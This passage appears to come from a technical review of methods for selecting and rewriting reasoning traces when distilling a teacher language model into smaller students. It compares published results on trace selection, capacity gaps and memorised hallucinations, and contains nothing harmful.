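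A different correct solution avoids this. For $7^{100}$, the developer could use a trace that lists the remainders 7, 10, 5, 9 and so on until they repeat. A developer with only one trace can instead insert steps. If the student fails to determine whether 2027 is prime, the developer can add divisions by the fourteen primes below 45, ending with $2027 = 43 \times 47 + 6$. Each line is simple arithmetic, and sampling the student again after the inserted lines shows whether it now reaches the flagged step. Inserting steps works only when the flagged step can be derived, so it doesn't help with facts such as the title of a film.

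An admission of uncertainty, like "I don't know" in a short answer, works better when the student lacks a fact. The later steps depend on that fact, so they have to become conditional, as in "If 2027 is prime, the remainder is 1." False flags are especially harmful here because they teach the student to doubt steps it can do. Only 32% of flags from the 90% labeller in the earlier example were true, so about two-thirds of the admissions would have this effect.

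### Evidence that small students need simpler traces

The best-known argument for keeping training data close to the student comes from Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They trained ten students on solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. One comparison set long, exploratory traces against short ones, and another set a 72-billion-parameter teacher against a 3-billion-parameter one. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the Qwen2.5 students:

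| Student size | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and the smallest did better with the small teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small models lack the necessary mathematical knowledge, since the gaps were smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. However, the tokens whose ranking changed most in training were words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". The small students may therefore have done worse partly because they copied a style they couldn't use, which is a different problem from missing knowledge.

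*Revisiting the Capacity Gap*, published in April 2026, compared the trained students with the same students before training, which the original study had not done. In most configurations, training on the teacher's solutions had made the Qwen students worse. The table above therefore mostly shows how much worse the students became under each method, and a method can look good simply because it changed the student less.

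Li, Yue and colleagues' remedy seems to be an example of this. They mixed one part long traces with four parts short ones, which raised the 3-billion-parameter student's average to 45.9, from 43.4 with short traces alone. But the mixed training used larger batches and so made only a tenth as many updates to the model. When *Revisiting the Capacity Gap* matched the batch sizes for a 7-billion-parameter student, training on the large teacher's solutions alone did at least as well as the equivalent mixture.

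The critique also used tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, where training usually did improve on the original student. Small students benefited relatively more from the weaker teacher in eight of the 11 tasks where training reliably helped. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning instead of their size, the pattern appeared in only two of ten tasks. A much more accurate teacher generally produced better students of every size, apparently because it supplied more correct traces. On a task about closing brackets, the students of the large and small teachers differed by an average of 18.5 points, but by only 0.25 points when both groups trained on the same problems.

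These are single runs with small test sets, but they weaken the case for simplifying every trace to suit a small student. They also mean that any filtering experiment needs the untrained student as a baseline.

### Selecting a correction that the student can reach

In their November 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues fitted the training data to each student's mistakes. The student first attempts each problem five times. Its *error rate* is the share of wrong answers:

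$$\alpha = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[A_k \ne A^*]$$

where $A_k$ is the answer to attempt $k$, $A^*$ is the correct answer and $K = 5$. Its *error consistency*, $\kappa$, is the share of the wrong answers that agree with the most common wrong one. Problems with no errors drop out. The rest fall into three groups:

| Type of failure | Rule | What the teacher provides |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | $\alpha \ge 0.6$, $\kappa \ge 0.8$ | Several ways out of the same mistake |
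| Inconsistent | $\alpha \ge 0.6$, $\kappa < 0.8$ | Complete, structured solutions using different approaches |
| Sporadic | $0 < \alpha < 0.6$ | The smallest change that repairs the attempt |

Suppose a student answers the $7^{100}$ problem with 11, 11, 11, 4 and the correct 9. Then $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 0.75$, so the failure is inconsistent. The groups are crude with only five attempts, because if the student makes three or four errors, they must all be identical for the failure to count as stubborn.

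The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, then receives one wrong attempt by the student and writes five candidate corrections. Each has a short reflection on the mistake, the part of the attempt worth keeping, and a continuation meant to reach the right answer. Zhu and colleagues discard candidates with a wrong final answer. They score each remaining candidate by the student's average log probability over the first eight sentences of the continuation, given the problem and the part worth keeping. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the training example. They score only the opening of the continuation because they expect the change of direction to be the hard part.

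In 90% of the examples, the student receives the problem and its wrong attempt, and learns to write the reflection and the corrected solution. In the other 10%, it receives only the problem.

Starting from about 395,000 problems, one pass of this pipeline produced 62,740 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and 65,760 for DeepSeek-Math 7B. Variations on the same sets of problems gave these average accuracies on five mathematics tests:

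| Training solution for each problem | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own solution, written from the problem alone | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Random correct candidate | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| Best score over the whole continuation | 77.3% | – |
| Best score over eight sentences | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Same eight-sentence score, but one minimal-correction prompt for every error | 72.9% | – |

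The window score added 2.4 points over random choice for the Llama student and 1.0 for the DeepSeek student. On the final, larger datasets, accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the Llama gain is fairly convincing and the DeepSeek gain less so. Zhu and colleagues also chose the window length by its accuracy on these tests, which may inflate the result. Windows of two, four and 16 sentences gave accuracies of 77.1%, 76.7% and 78.6%.

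The minimal-correction prompt in the last row kept as much of the student's own work as possible, but it did 3 points worse than training on the teacher's solutions. Staying close to the student's text was not enough, and most of the benefit depended on suiting the correction to the type of failure.

With 88,900 examples, the two students' averages reached 79.7% and 80.6%. LEMMA, an earlier method that also trains on corrected errors, reached 77.3% and 78.8% with the same number of examples. On the harder MATH test, however, LEMMA scored 2.6 and 1.8 points higher. One possible reason is that the pipeline drops every problem for which the teacher has no correct candidate, and those may be the hardest problems.

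### Rewriting the student's own attempts

*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) presents ReDiST, a method that starts from the student's draft even when the draft's answer is correct. It is designed for questions that require connecting facts from several supplied documents, such as whether the directors of two films share a nationality.

The student writes four drafts, and the method keeps the most promising one. If that draft's answer is right, a teacher revises the draft against the documents, removing unsupported claims and adding missing intermediate links. For example, a trace may name a film and then a nationality without identifying the director. If the answer is wrong, the teacher also receives the right answer and repairs the reasoning.

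The teacher writes four versions. A frozen model matched to the student reads the question, the documents and each version, then tries to answer. The method selects from the versions that lead the model to the right answer, choosing the one with which the model gives that answer the highest probability. If no version leads to the right answer, the student trains on its original draft if that was correct, and otherwise on the answer alone.

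Qwen3 8B, trained on questions from a dataset called MuSiQue, gave the following shares of exactly correct answers. The last two columns are for datasets on which it did not train:

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Answers without traces | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| Unedited correct drafts | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| Best unedited draft, chosen by the reading model | 55.2% | 57.7% | 55.0% |
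| Teacher's rewrite without seeing the draft | 55.4% | 48.3% | 57.0% |
| Full ReDiST | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% |
| Full ReDiST, with loss on the answers only | 57.3% | 41.7% | 48.0% |

Hiding the draft from the teacher lowered the score by 3 points on MuSiQue and by 20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. This is good evidence for having the teacher work from the student's attempt, though the benefit would be easy to miss in a test on familiar questions. Each score comes from about 1,000 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

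The last row is relevant to leaving steps out of the loss. The student could see each trace during training but learned to write only the answer that followed, and it did worse on both new datasets than before training. Excluding a whole trace is far more drastic than excluding one step, but the result fits the concern that a student gains little from text that someone else has to supply.

Li, Shi and colleagues caution that a correct answer from the reading model doesn't prove that each step is right, because the model also sees the documents. When a teacher that knows the answer repairs a step, it can write one that seems justified only in hindsight, so the developer should sample the student at the repaired steps and label them like any others.

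### Evidence for text the student would not have written

Liu, Yan and colleagues argued for nearly the opposite rule in December 2025. They reasoned that if a student should learn what its teacher does differently, the best trace is the one with the most sentences that are likely under the teacher but not under the student.

They compute the typical token probability of each sentence under both models. If the teacher's value exceeds the student's by more than 0.1, they call it a *teacher sentence*. For each problem they keep the response with the most teacher sentences. They compared this rule with random choice and with GRAPE, which keeps the response the student finds most probable. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests:

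| Teacher and student | Random | GRAPE | Most teacher sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 4B | 56.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 8B | 60.9% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5 7B | 56.0% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3 4B (newer, instruction-trained) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

The rule gave the best results in every setting, scoring 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than random choice. GRAPE did worse than random choice twice and better twice, so the probability the student assigned to a response made little difference in these experiments. When the students trained on science questions instead, accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond science test was 42.9% with the rule and 39.9% with random choice.

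The margins are modest. In the first setting, changing the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.15 lowered the result from 58.7% to 57.6%. The rule uses the number of sentences rather than their proportion of the response, so it tends to favour longer responses, and some of the gain may come from their length.

Liu, Yan and colleagues support their account by examining models that others had already distilled. In two such models, correct answers contained more teacher sentences than wrong ones. This correlation could arise because problems on which a student can imitate its teacher are easier in other ways.

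### Scores that reward both fit and novelty

Yang, Lai and colleagues tried to combine the two ideas in the *rank-surprisal ratio*, which they introduced in January 2026. Surprisal is the negative log probability of a token, so it is high for unexpected text. A token's rank is its place among the student's predictions, with 1 for the most probable. For a trace with tokens $t_k$, the ratio is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{Rank}(t_k), 100)}{\sum_k \text{Surprisal}(t_k)}$$

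Lower is better. A good trace contains tokens that the student doesn't expect but does rank among its leading alternatives. Applying the ratio to single tokens shows how it works:

| Teacher's token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An almost certain word | 90% | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| One of 20 equally likely words | 5% | 1 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| The right remainder, when the student gives 95% to a wrong one | 5% | 2 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
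| A word the student would hardly consider | 0.1% | 80 | 6.9 | 11.6 |

The ratio gives bad scores to text that is too familiar or too strange. But it gives good scores both to a harmless choice of words and to a number the student would get wrong 19 times out of 20, so it isn't a competence label, though it may be a useful guide to training value.

This score gave the best ranking of the 11 teachers, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.86. When Yang, Lai and colleagues used it to pick one of 33 traces for each problem, all five students scored 6 to 8 points higher than with random choice. Four of them also scored slightly higher than when trained on the best single teacher, by at most 1.2 points. As with local scoring, much of the gain could come from finding the right teacher.

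Lowering the limit on ranks from 100 to 50 reduces the correlation to 0.70, and a limit of 500 gives 0.82. Each correlation covers only 11 teachers, so it may be lower on new data.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues tested the ratio against LARK, their method of selecting traces whose loss should fall quickly. Let $\pi_t$ be the student's probabilities for every possible token at position $t$, and $\delta_t$ a list with 1 for the teacher's token and 0 elsewhere. For trace $k$, with $m$ tokens and average loss $\ell_k$, let

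$$B_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \lVert \pi_t - \delta_t \rVert^2$$

The score used to rank the traces for one problem is then proportional to

$$2B_k - \frac{\sum_i B_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}\,\ell_k$$

LARK scores a trace highly if the student's predictions are far from the teacher's tokens in squared distance, relative to the trace's loss. The squared distance is 0.95 for the word chosen from 20 equally likely options and about 1.8 for the remainder that the student gets confidently wrong, although both tokens have the same loss. LARK therefore favours the confident mistake, which gives the student a clear correction to learn from. The entropy weighting of Diao and colleagues is meant to protect what the student already does, so it gives the remainder about 7% of the weight of the word choice.

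Each method looks best in its own study. The following figures are the shares of test problems solved in at least one of five attempts, as reported by Yu, Zhao and colleagues:

| Student | Random | Rank-surprisal ratio | LARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.4% | 50.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.0% | 22.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.8% | 32.4% | 41.1% |

The ratio is barely better than random choice here. When Li, Shi and colleagues compared LARK with the ratio for selecting student-written traces, LARK scored 3 points lower on MuSiQue and less than 1 point higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

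The two groups also disagree about which teachers are good. Both trained Qwen2.5 7B on 11 teachers' solutions to 5,000 problems. Yang, Lai and colleagues found that the two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus were the three worst teachers, while Yu, Zhao and colleagues found them among the best on the AMC mathematics competition. The tests and scoring differed, but the near reversal of the ranking suggests that the training setup matters as much as the selection rule. Developers therefore have reason to test either score on their own student model before relying on it.

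### Whether the two cases conflict

Considered only as rules for choosing between traces, the two do conflict. If the teacher finds two responses equally likely, Liu, Yan and colleagues prefer the one that the student finds less likely, and Zhu and colleagues prefer the other. But neither rule establishes whether the student could derive the steps, and the examples below show how far probability and competence can come apart:

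| | Student can derive the step | Student can't derive the step |
|---|---|---|
| High average probability | "$100 = 12 \times 8 + 4$" | A long, predictable sentence ending in a remainder the student would get wrong |
| Low average probability | "A century is eight dozen and four" | "By Fermat's little theorem, $7^{12} \equiv 1$", for a student that never uses the theorem |

A teacher sentence may be within the student's competence or beyond it. A sentence with a typical token probability of 0.80 for the teacher and 0.65 for the student passes the cut-off, although the student might always express the same content in other words. Liu, Yan and colleagues state that the student may still be able to produce such a sentence. Many of those they found near the start of a solution analysed the problem or planned the work, which a student may be able to do but seldom does unprompted. Training it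 to do so more often could raise accuracy without teaching it any step beyond its competence.

Selecting reachable traces also gives the student something new. Zhu and colleagues train only on problems that the student got wrong at least once, and the corrections contain something that its failed attempt did not. They use their score to pick the most accessible of several unfamiliar continuations. The two studies also used different material, as one corrected mistakes in fairly short solutions and the other chose among long traces from reasoning models.

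The results are therefore compatible with two accounts. In the simpler one, students learn most from steps that they rarely write but have a basis for. In the account of Kim and colleagues, distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve only when it adds new knowledge. To separate the two, a developer could collect improbable steps, sample the student at each one to test whether it can derive the step, and build one training set with the derivable steps and another with the rest. Both sets would have the same teachers, problem types, trace lengths and average probabilities. If competence matters beyond probability, students trained on the second set should invent more steps on new problems. None of the selection studies made this comparison.

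### What answer accuracy misses

Nearly all the results in this section measure final-answer accuracy, which can rise while a student's reasoning gets worse. Suppose a test asks for the remainder when $2^{n-1}$ is divided by $n$, and $n$ is an odd prime in 60% of the problems. A student that always writes "$n$ is prime, so the remainder is 1" scores at least 60%, although it never has a basis for claiming that $n$ is prime. If it solved 40% of the problems by calculating the remainder before training, its measured accuracy would rise by at least 20 points.

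Counting confabulated steps takes more work. The developer can sample solutions from the trained student, extract the claims that a program or a person can check, and record how many are false. True claims need a further test on similar cases, because a student that calls both 2027 and 2021 prime had no good basis for its correct claim about 2027. Comparing the share of checked claims that are unfounded before and after training would show whether a filter worked. Among the selection studies, Li, Shi and colleagues come closest to this measurement, but they give only one example. In it, a student trained by a rival method added a co-director from an unrelated film and answered wrongly, while the ReDiST student kept to the two directors in question.

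Atmakuru and Goyal did count false statements, in their November 2026 study of models that memorise their own hallucinations. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact, depending on the model and the dataset. To measure how well a model retained a falsehood $h$, they turned it into a multiple-choice question in which $h$ counted as the right answer. If $a_j(h)$ is the recall score at saved version $j$ of the model, and the model wrote $h$ just after version $p$, the memorisation score is

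$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a_j(h) - a_p(h)$$

where $T$ is the last version. On questions about a set of stories and articles, the average score was 5.66 points for falsehoods from rewarded solutions and 0.47 for those from questions outside the training set. On trivia, the averages were 4.01 and −0.13. The probability of writing the falsehood in answer to the original question also rose after the update, so the effect isn't confined to multiple choice. The models also became less willing to abstain when asked about the falsehoods they had been rewarded for.

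A step can do harm even when the student wrote it, so these findings matter for every treatment that favours the student's own text, including unedited drafts with correct answers and the parts of an attempt that a teacher keeps. Memorisation was strongest on questions that a model seldom answered correctly, where a developer most wants to keep the few correct attempts.

In Zhu and colleagues' pipeline, the student's wrong attempt appears in the prompt and is excluded from the loss, so the student learns to write only the reflection and the corrected solution. A developer can do the same with any draft and use a verifier to check the text that remains in the loss. How much this helps in mathematics is unknown, because Atmakuru and Goyal studied recalled facts and reinforcement learning. A model that has memorised a false sum can still recalculate it, which it can't do with a false date.
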